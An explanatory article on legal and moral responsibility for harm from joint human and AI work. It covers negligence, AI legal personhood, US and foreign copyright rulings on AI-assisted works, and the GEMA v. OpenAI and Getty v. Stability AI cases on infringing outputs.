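# Attributing responsibility for harm caused by joint human and AI work

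## Who is involved and what responsibility means

People now work with AI systems to write, diagnose patients, book travel and answer customers, and some of this joint work causes harm. Attributing responsibility means deciding who should answer for the harm, and to what extent. Lawyers ask who must pay, philosophers ask who deserves blame, psychologists study whom people blame, and computer scientists try to measure how much of the work came from the person and how much from the machine. Their answers often conflict, partly because they use "responsibility" to mean different things.

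Many of the harms are mundane. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist and the airline then denied responsibility for the promise. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes how lawyers in several countries have cited court cases that an AI model had made up. Few such disputes have reached a judgment. Tom Whittaker, who advised on a July 2026 statement of English law, writes in his account of it, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that there are still very few AI liability cases in the courts. Lawyers therefore reason mostly from existing rules on defective products, careless employees and bad professional advice.

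### The parties, in an invented case

In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses an AI tool to draft medication instructions for its patients. A vendor supplies the tool, which runs on a model that another company trained. For one patient, the tool drafts instructions with ten times the right dose. A nurse approves them after a quick look, and the patient suffers a $1,000,000 loss.

The nurse is the user, the person who instructs an AI system, supervises it or relies on its output. The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own business. It often employs the user, as it does here. The vendor built a model into a product and sold it. The developer trained the model. The patient is the victim. One company can hold two of these positions, and when two companies hold them, a customer may not notice. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the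 Victim?*, give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Real supply chains are longer than this. The Law Commission lists separate steps for preparing training data, training the model, designing software around it, fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task), testing it, releasing it and monitoring it. A different firm in a different country may carry out each step. In the commission's medical example, a healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnostic system. That company takes a general model from a developer and fine-tunes it on data that a specialist firm has helped to prepare. The provider can stop using the system at any time but may have had little say in its design. The data firm never meets a patient, yet its choices may have shaped the system a good deal. When courts decide who owed the victim a duty of care, they consider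 both closeness to the victim and power to prevent the harm, and in a chain like this one those belong to different firms.

### Why nobody can sue the AI system

Only a legal person can owe money, stand trial or defend a lawsuit. Humans, companies and public bodies are legal persons, but AI systems are not. A victim therefore cannot sue an AI system, a prosecutor cannot charge one, and it owns nothing that could be used to pay damages. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws saying that AI systems are not legal persons, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece that finds such laws premature. The Law Commission considers whether very advanced systems might one day need some form of legal personality, but makes no proposal.

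Air Canada tried to get round this by presenting its chatbot, in effect, as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, for which the airline is responsible. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from making a related argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a California version of the clinic case, the vendor could still argue that the nurse should have caught the error, but not that the model caused the harm autonomously. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would make companies liable for any harm involving AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy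 and Consumer Protection answered that victims must prove the same things as before, and that no defendant in California appeared to have used the barred defence.

The AI system's lack of legal status also helps defendants. Under vicarious liability, an employer normally answers for the wrongs its employees commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Whittaker reports that under English law this rule does not apply to an AI system, because there is no legal person whose wrong the employer could answer for. A clinic pays for the mistake if its nurse misreads a chart, but if an AI tool produces a wrong dose, the patient's lawyer has to find a person or company that did something wrong, or a rule that makes someone pay without any wrongdoing.

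### Cause, blame, liability and the duty to explain

Someone who calls the nurse "responsible" for the overdose may mean that the nurse's approval was one of its causes. They may mean that the nurse did wrong and deserves moral blame. They may mean that the nurse is liable, and so has a legal duty to compensate the patient or accept some other remedy. Or they may mean that the nurse should explain what happened and put it right, which many writers call accountability. Any of these can be true without the others.

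People who cause a death do not always deserve blame. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, describes a driver who drinks from a glass that someone has secretly drugged, loses control on the way home and kills a pedestrian. People usually look for intention, control and knowledge before they blame someone, and this driver did not intend harm, could not control the car and did not know of the danger. In a second example, an attentive driver within the speed limit hits a pedestrian who dashes into the road. Both drivers will probably feel terrible, but neither deserves blame. Blame does not strictly require intention, though. Professionals who carelessly fail to watch for a risk, when doing so is part of their role, can deserve blame for harm that nobody wanted, and the nurse faces this kind of blame. People do not blame the AI system, much as they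 do not blame a toddler, because it cannot respond to moral reasons. When the people involved do not meet the conditions for blame either, some philosophers see a "responsibility gap", harm for which no one can be blamed.

People also assign blame where there is no legal liability. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to the harm, including a fake kidnapping and a leaked manuscript. After learning what counts as legal fault, the participants divided it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI system, even though it could never owe damages. Blame without liability is also common between humans. A nurse who approves fifty drafts without reading them has behaved badly even if they all happen to be correct, but no patient has a claim because none was harmed.

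Conversely, an employer can be liable for harm that few people would blame it for. A clinic that chose its AI tool with care and trained its nurses well is still liable to a patient harmed by a nurse's carelessness. English law goes further for some bodies, such as National Health Service hospital trusts, which owe their patients a duty that they cannot hand to anyone else. Whittaker notes that such a trust cannot escape liability by showing that an outside developer caused the defect in its AI tool.

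The duty to explain and put right is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a victim can be compensated without anyone fulfilling it. An insurer might pay the patient in full while nobody at the clinic can explain how the wrong dose got through. Even if a court found that nobody had been careless, someone would still have to tell the patient what happened, correct the record and check the other drafts. Ye (2026) emphasizes this duty in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, where accountability covers who must explain an error, revise the decision and deal with the consequences. Ye sees the danger in an "unowned judgment", one that shapes consequential work while no person or institution is ready to stand behind it. Khomkhunsorn adds a psychological cause: people who rely heavily on an AI system may stop seeing its results as their own, and then feel no need to justify them.

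### Three ways of working together

How hard it is to say who contributed what depends on how the person and the AI system divide the work.

In the first arrangement the AI system advises and a person decides. A doctor looks at a scan, the software suggests a tumour, and the doctor accepts or rejects the suggestion. On paper the decision belongs wholly to the doctor. But seeing the suggestion influences the doctor's judgement, and nobody can rerun the consultation without the software to find out what the doctor would have decided alone. Nor can anyone reliably find out why the software made its suggestion. Rejecting the advice does not protect the doctor from blame either. The Law Commission points out that there is evidence that AI systems do better than people on some diagnostic tests, so a doctor who overrules a correct suggestion might also be careless.

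In the second case, a person instructs and the AI system produces a text, an image or some code. The number of words each wrote is a misleading measure of their contributions. Ye observes that a person may write every sentence of a piece whose central angle came from the AI system, and that an AI system may generate most of the text while carrying out a plan the person had already formed. In academic peer review, one reviewer may read a paper closely and use a model to polish the wording of the verdict. Another may submit a review that looks the same but consists of objections that a model wrote and the reviewer could not defend. In 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference, hid prompts to catch reviewers who used AI models where its rules forbade them, and rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that detecting a model in a review does not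 show which judgements the reviewer had delegated, or whether the reviewer could have defended them.

In the third, a person supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps with little human input. In the Law Commission's example, an agent asked to arrange a holiday picks the destination, searches for rooms, pays for flights and perhaps negotiates with the hotel's own agent. The person contributes only the request and any failure to stop what the agent does. To judge that contribution, an investigator has to work out what the supervisor could have seen and whether there was time to act on it. This is harder when several agents work together. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research on how such teamwork fails, describes one agent's output becoming the next agent's input, so that an error grows as it passes between agents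 and becomes hard to trace. It also finds that organisations reduce people to clicking a button, with nobody sure who has the authority to decide.

The clinic case falls between the first two arrangements, because the tool wrote the instructions and the nurse decided whether to send them. It would move into the third if the clinic changed one setting so that drafts went to patients automatically unless a nurse objected within an hour. The wrong dose and the patient's loss would be the same, but the nurse's role would have changed from approving the error to not stopping it.

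### Tort law and the elements of negligence

Tort law lets people claim compensation when someone else wrongfully harms them. Judges developed most of it case by case. It is separate from criminal law, where the state prosecutes and punishes, and from contract law, which concerns promises between the parties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sorts torts into intentional harm, harm through carelessness (negligence), and strict liability, where the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. Strict liability covers some products, dangerous animals and unusually dangerous activities. Most harm from joint human and AI work is unintended, so most claims are for negligence.

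The person who sues, the plaintiff, has to prove each element of negligence, and has to show that it is more likely true than not. Some lists give four elements and some five, depending on whether they split causation in two:

1. Duty. The defendant owed the victim reasonable care. In American courts the judge usually settles this.
2. Breach. The defendant fell short of that care. The ordinary yardstick, in Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, is a reasonable and prudent person in similar circumstances, with adjustments for some groups, among them doctors whom patients sue for malpractice.
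3. Factual causation. The harm would not have happened but for the breach.
4. Legal causation. The link between the breach and the harm is close enough, which mostly means that a harm of this kind was foreseeable.
5. Damage. The victim suffered a real injury or loss, here $1,000,000.

In the clinic case, a duty of care is easy to establish for the nurse and the clinic, who were treating the patient, and much harder to establish for the vendor and the developer, who had never heard of the patient. Whether anyone breached a duty depends on facts we aren't given, such as how many drafts the nurse had to approve that day and what the vendor had tested.

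Arguing that a harm was unforeseeable protects defendants less than they might hope. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes every test and then, for reasons nobody can discover, injures an infant while cleaning. The maker could argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury. The likely reply is that a machine moving around a home might foreseeably hurt a child, however small the chance, even if nobody could foresee exactly how. The maker's better defence is that it took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that succeeds, the family may have no one to sue. By the same reasoning, the vendor of a tool that writes dosing instructions could hardly call a wrong dose unforeseeable, even if it had no idea that this model would multiply a dose by ten.

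Factual causation does little to narrow down who is responsible. The overdose would not have happened if the model had produced the right dose, or if the nurse had read the draft properly and spotted the mistake. Each failure is therefore a cause of the whole loss. If the patient proves negligence against more than one party, a jury in most American states will have to assign each a percentage of the fault.

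## How copyright law separates human from AI contributions

Copyright officials and judges split a finished text or picture into parts and ask who created each one, whereas jurors who divide fault give each party a percentage. In 1965 the official in charge of American copyright registration was already asking whether a computer had merely assisted an author or had conceived and executed the work itself, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a report on what copyright covers when people create with AI. The answers decide who owns what, but a user who is not the author of an AI output may still be liable if the output copies someone else's work.

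Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy and distribute a work. In the United States it arises as soon as the author writes the work down or records it. Authors can also register the work with the Copyright Office, a federal agency that receives about half a million applications a year. Registration is optional, but an American owner generally must apply before suing a copier. The Office's examiners are therefore often the first to decide which parts of a work a human made.

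Examiners apply rules much older than generative AI. Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so a novelist may write about a shipwrecked sailor but may not copy another novelist's sentences about one. The expression also needs a little creativity. In 1991, in a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court rejected the theory that effort alone earns copyright. The author also has to be human. American courts have rejected copyright claims over a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden. In a case about a book whose words supposedly came from spirits, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, protected people's selection and arrangement of the messages but not the messages themselves.

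### What an applicant has to do

The procedure for works that contain AI-generated material comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023). An applicant has to:

1. Check how much AI-generated material the work contains. Trivial amounts, which lawyers call "de minimis", need no mention.
2. Use the Standard Application, because the simpler forms have no field for excluding material.
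3. Name the human author and briefly describe what that person contributed. Neither the AI system nor the company behind it goes on the form as an author merely because the applicant used it.
4. Exclude the AI-generated material, again with a brief description.

An applicant who isn't sure how to identify the AI-generated material in a registration application can state that the work contains some, and the Copyright Office will contact them. The registration then covers only the human part. If a novelist lets a model write one chapter of twenty, the registration covers the other nineteen and perhaps the arrangement of the whole book. Anyone could reprint the model's chapter on its own without infringing the copyright.

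The examiner usually sees only the finished work and the application form, so the system depends on honest applicants. Those who failed to disclose AI material in an earlier application can correct the record with a supplementary registration. If they don't, the Copyright Office may cancel the registration. A court may also disregard it in a lawsuit if the applicant knowingly gave false information and the Office would have refused registration had it known the truth.

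Many uses of AI need no disclaimer. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report distinguishes AI that assists a human author from AI that replaces one. A writer who asks a model for an outline and then writes the book keeps full copyright in it, but a writer who uses the same model to produce the chapters has no copyright in the text of those chapters, because the model makes the expressive choices.

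### Why prompts count as ideas

The U.S. Copyright Office's most contested position is that prompts alone do not make the user an author. It accepts that a prompt can be creative and may have its own copyright as a piece of writing. But it regards the prompt as a description of what the user wants, which is an idea, and the output as one of many ways to carry out that idea. Its 2023 guidance gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style. The user can expect a poem that mentions copyright and sounds roughly like Shakespeare, but the model determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line, which are what copyright protects in a poem.

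For its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office tested a long prompt in Google's Gemini. The prompt asked for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, and it specified the lighting, the framing and "highly detailed wood". The image included the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the detailed wood. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, colouring and expression, which the prompt had left open, and gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

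The legal argument rests on disputes between people. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what software should do but wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, but he was not held to be an author either. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), however, a man who had a printer redraw a set of maps to his detailed instructions did count as the author, because the printer had only carried out those instructions, a process the court called "rote or mechanical transcription". So people can have someone else carry out a work and remain its author, provided that whoever carries it out has no expressive decisions left to make. The Copyright Office thinks an image generator is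 much more like the programmers than the printer.

These cases concern who counts as an author when several people contribute, and the U.S. Copyright Office uses them only as an analogy. Under American law, a user and an AI system cannot be joint authors, because a joint work requires two or more authors who intend to merge their contributions, and an AI system is not an author and cannot form that intention. An AI system also cannot sign a contract that would make its output a "work made for hire", which belongs to whoever commissioned it. As a result, when a user gives an image generator vague instructions, nobody owns the part of the image the user did not create, whereas a human painter given vague instructions by a client would own that part.

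Writing more prompts does not strengthen a user's claim to copyright in the output. Effort does not count toward copyright, so the hours a user spends are irrelevant. The Copyright Office also compares each new prompt to re-rolling dice, because it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

Several people who sent comments to the US Copyright Office disagreed with its view that prompting alone does not make a user the author of the output. One compared a user who keeps prompting to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until the picture looks right. The copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception should be its author. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, instead likened repeated prompting to spinning a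 roulette wheel. The painter comparison is weaker than the professors' argument, because each dab stays where the painter put it, while a new prompt to an image generator could replace the whole picture. The Office concedes that a very detailed prompt could contain the expression a user wants, and objects only that the prompt does not control what the system does with it. That objection depends on how well the systems follow instructions, so it could stop being true.

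### The human contributions that count

Copyright can protect a person's own work that remains visible in an AI system's output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face surrounded by rosebuds and gave the drawing to an image generator with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The result, *Rose Enigma*, kept the outline of the mask, the placement of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves. The generator added the realistic lips and nose, the lighting and the shadows. The U.S. Copyright Office registered only the human drawing, to the extent that it was perceptible in the final picture.

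Selecting and arranging material also counts as human authorship. The usual example is another work by Kashtanova, the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova wrote the text, and Midjourney, an image generator, produced the pictures. The Office first registered the book without knowing about Midjourney. When it found out, it replaced the registration in February 2023 with a narrower one that covers the text, the choice of images and the arrangement of images and text on each page. The new registration excludes the images themselves, although Kashtanova reported using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts" to get them. Someone who reprinted whole pages would infringe the copyright, but someone who printed a single picture on a T-shirt probably would not.

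The U.S. Copyright Office generally refuses protection for a selection of only two or three elements, and it does not consider choosing one AI output from several a creative act.

A person can also modify what the system produced. Some tools let a user regenerate a selected part of an image, for example to turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that this can give users control over individual elements, and it decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough for copyright protection. Text raises the same question. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, the lawyer for an author named Shupe argued that she had adjusted "almost every line" of a text that ChatGPT had drafted. The Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text, but not the sentences.

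### Thaler and the work with no human author

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author and claimed no creative contribution of his own. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal trial court upheld the refusal in 2023, as did the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, in March 2025. The appeals judges reasoned that several provisions of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application asks for the author's nationality or home country.

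The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, explains that this settles little for people who work with AI. The D.C. Circuit expressly left open how much human direction is enough, because Thaler had claimed none. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law, but that neither the agencies nor the courts have drawn a bright line for how much a human must contribute to get a patent or a copyright.

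### Allen and the 624 prompts

Jason Allen's copyright case concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney in 2022 that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He said he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned four images. He picked one, had the system generate four variations on it, and picked one of those. He then retouched the image in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

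The Office told Allen that his retouching contained new creative work and that it would consider registering the retouching if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had made. He refused because he wanted copyright in the whole picture. The Office rejected two requests for reconsideration, and he sued in 2024.

Allen's best argument compares his work to photography. In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied a portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that the photograph had no author because a machine had produced it. The Supreme Court disagreed because Napoleon Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted, giving visible form to his own conception. Photographers imagine a picture, set up the conditions for it, let a machine make it and discard the attempts that fail. Allen says he worked the same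 way, choosing the scene, tone, period style, colours and composition, and refining until an image matched what he had in mind. A tourist's lucky snapshot may involve far less thought and still get copyright. On this view, the Copyright Office demands a precision from AI users that it has never demanded from photographers.

Allen also argues that an artist can become the author of something unplanned by choosing to keep it. He relies on *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a dispute about engravings of old paintings. The appeals court remarked that if a clap of thunder makes a copyist's hand slip, the copyist may adopt the accidental variation and copyright it. Allen reasons that if an artist can adopt an accident, he can adopt an image that took him 624 attempts to find.

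In its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026), the U.S. Copyright Office agreed that using a machine such as a camera does not prevent authorship. It added that a photographer may own little of a photograph, because copyright covers only what reflects the photographer's own decisions about things like pose, lighting and background. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures* (2013), a photographer had taken a picture of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders in front of a church. The court held that his copyright did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church under a bright blue sky, because he had created none of them. Courts already divide photographs into elements and ask where each came from, and the Office says it did the same with Allen's picture.

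The Office then used Midjourney's documentation to show how loosely prompts steered the system. Midjourney recommended short prompts and warned that anything left out would be random and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. One prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", had produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. The Office argued that because the same words led to such different pictures, the person who wrote them cannot have decided what the picture looks like.

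The Office read the thunderclap remark about adoption as applying to variations made by the copyist's own hand. On that reading, engravers may adopt their own slips, but approving someone else's engraving does not make them its author. Allen had conceded that choosing one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. The 2025 report also quotes an earlier objection by the law professors Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo that if approving a finished work were enough, copyright would in effect give people rights in ideas. The Office's position on adoption is the stronger one, because without some such limit anyone who commissioned a painting and accepted it would be its author.

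The camera argument is harder to settle. The Office shows convincingly that photographers own only the elements they controlled, but less convincingly that Allen controlled none. He says his prompts covered composition and colour, which photographers can get credit for. Nobody can check this because he never showed the Office his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The Office could say only that he had not claimed to specify the number of figures, their dresses or the placement of the light.

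The court may not settle any of this. It reviews the refusal under administrative law, which asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, a standard that favors agencies. The Office argues that even if Allen wins, the most he can get is reconsideration of his application. Both sides finished their written arguments early in 2026. At the end of August 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, a page that tracks the case's filings, listed no ruling.

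### A photograph in Van Gogh's style

Ankit Sahni may have a stronger claim than Allen, because he started with his own photograph, of a sunset over a building. He had the AI image tool RAGHAV redo it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board refused to register the result, *Suryast*, in December 2023. It found that Sahni had too little creative control over what RAGHAV produced, and that the picture, unlike *Rose Enigma*, did not clearly show his own work. On 8 May 2026 he sued in a federal court in California.

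The IP & Media Law Updates article argues that the sunset and the style are both plainly visible, so it is unclear what Sahni is supposed to disclaim. Part of that argument is weak, because the Office treats an instruction like choosing Van Gogh's style as an unprotected idea. But if the photograph is recognisable in the result, the Office's own rule should protect it to that extent, as it protected Kashtanova's drawing. The rule is harder to apply to *Suryast* than to *Rose Enigma*, where an examiner could point to the human lines. In *Suryast*, the tool changed the whole surface of the picture, so the human composition and the machine's brushwork occupy the same places.

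The article also reports a broader criticism, that the U.S. Copyright Office promises to judge each case on its facts but in practice rejects any work whose expression an AI system helped to shape. According to the Office, it had registered thousands of works that people made using AI by January 2026, which is evidence against a blanket rejection. But those registrations cover the human contributions, so they don't show that the Office has drawn the line between human and AI contributions in the right place.

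Other countries have treated the same picture differently. India's copyright office registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI tool as co-author, then issued a notice of withdrawal a year later. Canada's copyright office registered it through an automated system that does not review authorship. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, has asked a court to correct the register.

### A court that found a prompter to be an author

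In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case much like Allen's. The plaintiff had made an image with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and sued someone for using it. Like American courts, the Beijing court required an author to be human, but it found that the plaintiff was the author. He had chosen more than 150 prompts and kept adjusting the result, which the court considered to reflect his "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

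Allen used about four times as many prompts, so the number of prompts cannot explain the different outcomes. The Beijing court treated choosing and refining prompts as part of making the picture, while the Copyright Office treats it as describing a picture that something else makes. The Beijing court's ruling does not bind other Chinese courts.

Japanese guidelines from 2024 also leave open the possibility that prompters qualify as authors, and list the content of the prompts, the number of attempts and the choice among outputs as factors to consider. South Korean guidance is closer to the American position and limits protection to what a person adds or changes afterwards. Under a quite different British statute from 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. This avoids the question of who controlled the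 expression, but the UK Intellectual Property Office noted in 2022 that no court had yet applied the rule to AI.

### Asking who controlled each element

The American decisions follow one method, even where people dispute the result. An examiner lists the elements of a work that copyright could protect, asks whether a person or the AI system determined each one, and credits the person only with those the person determined. For *Zarya of the Dawn*, the elements were the words, the pictures, and the arrangement of both. The method does not measure how much of the work each contributed, and the Copyright Office told Allen that it did not want precise proportions. A person who made a tenth of a work can hold copyright in that tenth if it is creative enough.

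The method works well when the elements are separate, like words and pictures on a page, but badly when they merge, as in *Suryast*. It also depends on records of the process, which Allen kept to himself.

The same method gives an odd result in the clinic case. If the nurse had rewritten two paragraphs of the draft before sending it, the nurse could be the author of those paragraphs but nothing else. Approving the rest would not make the nurse its author, just as choosing one of Midjourney's images did not make Allen its author. In a negligence claim, though, that approval would be the patient's lawyer's main argument against the nurse. Copyright would not cover the wrong dose at all, since a number is not expression. A person can therefore be at fault for letting an error through without being its author. Courts that used the copyright method to assign responsibility for harm would have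 to ask who could have prevented each part of the output, as well as who shaped it.

The U.S. Copyright Office limited its 2025 conclusion about prompts to "current generally available technology" and said that a different conclusion may be right if prompts come to control expression well enough. It also told the court in Allen's case that the dispute does not concern models released since early 2025, which let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The version of Midjourney that Allen used only let him accept or reject an entire image, and there was no evidence that his first 623 prompts had influenced how it handled the last.

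The comparison with dice fits newer models less well, because a user can now keep most of a picture and change one sleeve. The Office's 2023 guidance considered a similar case, in which users ask a model to revise a text, and concluded that they gain influence but the model still determines how to carry out each request. That reasoning gets weaker as requests get more specific, since a user who dictates the sleeve's colour, length and cut leaves much less for the model to determine. But some systems already rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, and the Office expects that more automation of this kind could leave users with less control.

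## Who answers for an AI output that infringes

When a chatbot gives a user somebody else's copyrighted text, the user and the company that runs the chatbot have both helped to cause the copying. It would not have happened without the user's prompt, and it would have been very unlikely if the company had not trained the model on the text. In November 2025 a German court and an English court each had to decide who was responsible, and both rejected an AI company's argument that the user controlled the output.

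### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine popular German songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled on the case in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models 4 and 4o on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT what a song's lyrics were, how the chorus went and what the first verse was. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words came from the model. It returned large parts of five songs. For the other four, it got a verse, a chorus or a few lines right and made up the rest. The court found that these partly invented outputs infringed too, even for "Männer", where only four lines totaling fifteen words were correct.

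OpenAI replied that users steer the creative process and use the software as an aid. On this view the user alone makes the copy, because the prompt starts the generation and largely determines its content. OpenAI also said that it cannot know in advance what its model will produce. If the court had accepted that users make the copies, the claim over copies in the outputs could have failed, because German law lets private individuals make some copies for their own use. Companies cannot rely on that exception.

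OpenAI also accused GEMA of provoking the outputs. GEMA's lawyers had tried their prompts several times, and had put some of them to customised versions of the chatbot set up as an "expert on song lyrics". To show that users can provoke outputs, OpenAI submitted a riddle made of thirteen small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath" and multiplying six by six. The chatbot had to join the answers into one sentence, which contained lines from two of the songs. The judges accepted that a user can provoke an output, but thought the riddle helped GEMA because GEMA's few plain questions were nothing like it.

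In German law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically brings it about. To decide who that was, the court used *Tatherrschaft* (control over the act), a concept from criminal law. It found that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and was responsible for their architecture and their memorisation of the songs. The prompts had supplied none of the words, and merely triggering a copy with a prompt did not make the user its maker.

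The court contrasted ChatGPT with online services that record radio broadcasts for their customers, where the customer counts as the maker of the copy because the service only provides the equipment. The court also rejected a comparison with online marketplaces, which are not responsible for the content of their sellers' offers.

Part of the ruling hardly depends on prompts. Copyright holders also have the exclusive right to make a work available to the public, and a company can infringe that right by letting people retrieve the work, even if nobody does. The court held that OpenAI infringed this right by opening its chatbot to the public when the lyrics could be retrieved from the model.

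The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how widely it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages in an amount still to be determined. It dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

The judges said that control could pass to a user who provokes an output, but they did not have to decide when. The riddle is an easy case because its writer had in effect chosen every word. Cases where someone pastes in the first verse of a song and asks for the second, or tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, fall somewhere between the riddle and GEMA's questions. The judgment is also not final. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in Hogan Lovells' case tracker, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

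### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs, and the previews on its websites carry a watermark reading "Getty Images" or "iStock", one of its brands. Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, sometimes added versions of these watermarks to the pictures it made. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (High Court, 2025), Getty first claimed that both the training and the outputs infringed its copyright. It dropped these claims shortly before closing arguments, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed outputs. Getty's remaining claim about outputs was that the watermarks infringed its trade marks, so the court decided responsibility for them under trade mark law.

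A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark, which requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the use. Earlier European rulings had cleared several intermediaries on this ground. Google was not using a brand name when advertisers paid for their ads to appear in searches for it. Sellers, not eBay, used the marks in eBay listings, and Amazon did not use a perfume brand by storing bottles for another seller. Stability sought to be cleared on the same ground. Its barrister argued that the user was completely in control of the model, but conceded under questioning that this was an overstatement.

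The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, relied on expert evidence from Professor Farid. He agreed that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but contrasted this with painting in Photoshop, where the painter places every pixel. Users of Stable Diffusion write a prompt, push a button and then lose control of the output. They also have no control over the training data. If nobody had trained the model on pictures of dogs, he said, he could ask for dogs all day and never get one.

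Stability, on the other hand, trained the later versions itself and could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data. It also filtered outputs and checked prompts for celebrities' names on its own online platforms. The experts on both sides agreed that the model produced watermarks because it had learned from pictures that had them. Stability argued that nobody would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture, but this undermined its case because the judge found it very difficult to see how users could control when something they did not want appeared. Stability's terms made users responsible for their images, but terms of use don't change who actually has control.

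The judge recognised that Stability had more control over users of its own platforms than over people who downloaded the model and could change the code and train it further. She still held Stability responsible for downloads of the versions it had trained, but found it not liable for the release of the earliest versions through another group's web pages.

Getty won very little. Its success rested on two example images with iStock watermarks and one with a Getty watermark, and the judge could not tell how many others there had been. There was no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark with the later models. The judge called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope" and awarded no additional damages. Getty also lost its remaining copyright claim, that the model was itself an infringing copy of its photographs, because the model did not store them.

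The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that Getty nonetheless welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the model's provider, not the user, is responsible for the marks. That reading is fair for unwanted watermarks but too broad for outputs in general. The judge accepted that users who prompt the model for child abuse images are criminally responsible for them. She also thought that whether ordinary users see themselves as responsible for an image may depend on whether they set out to create it.

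In a December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on its remaining copyright claim but refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings. She also had the court's order record that Getty had abandoned its other copyright claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty's appeal would reach the Court of Appeal that week. The appeal is about whether the model is an infringing copy, so it may not address who controls the outputs.

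### Wanting an output and supplying its content

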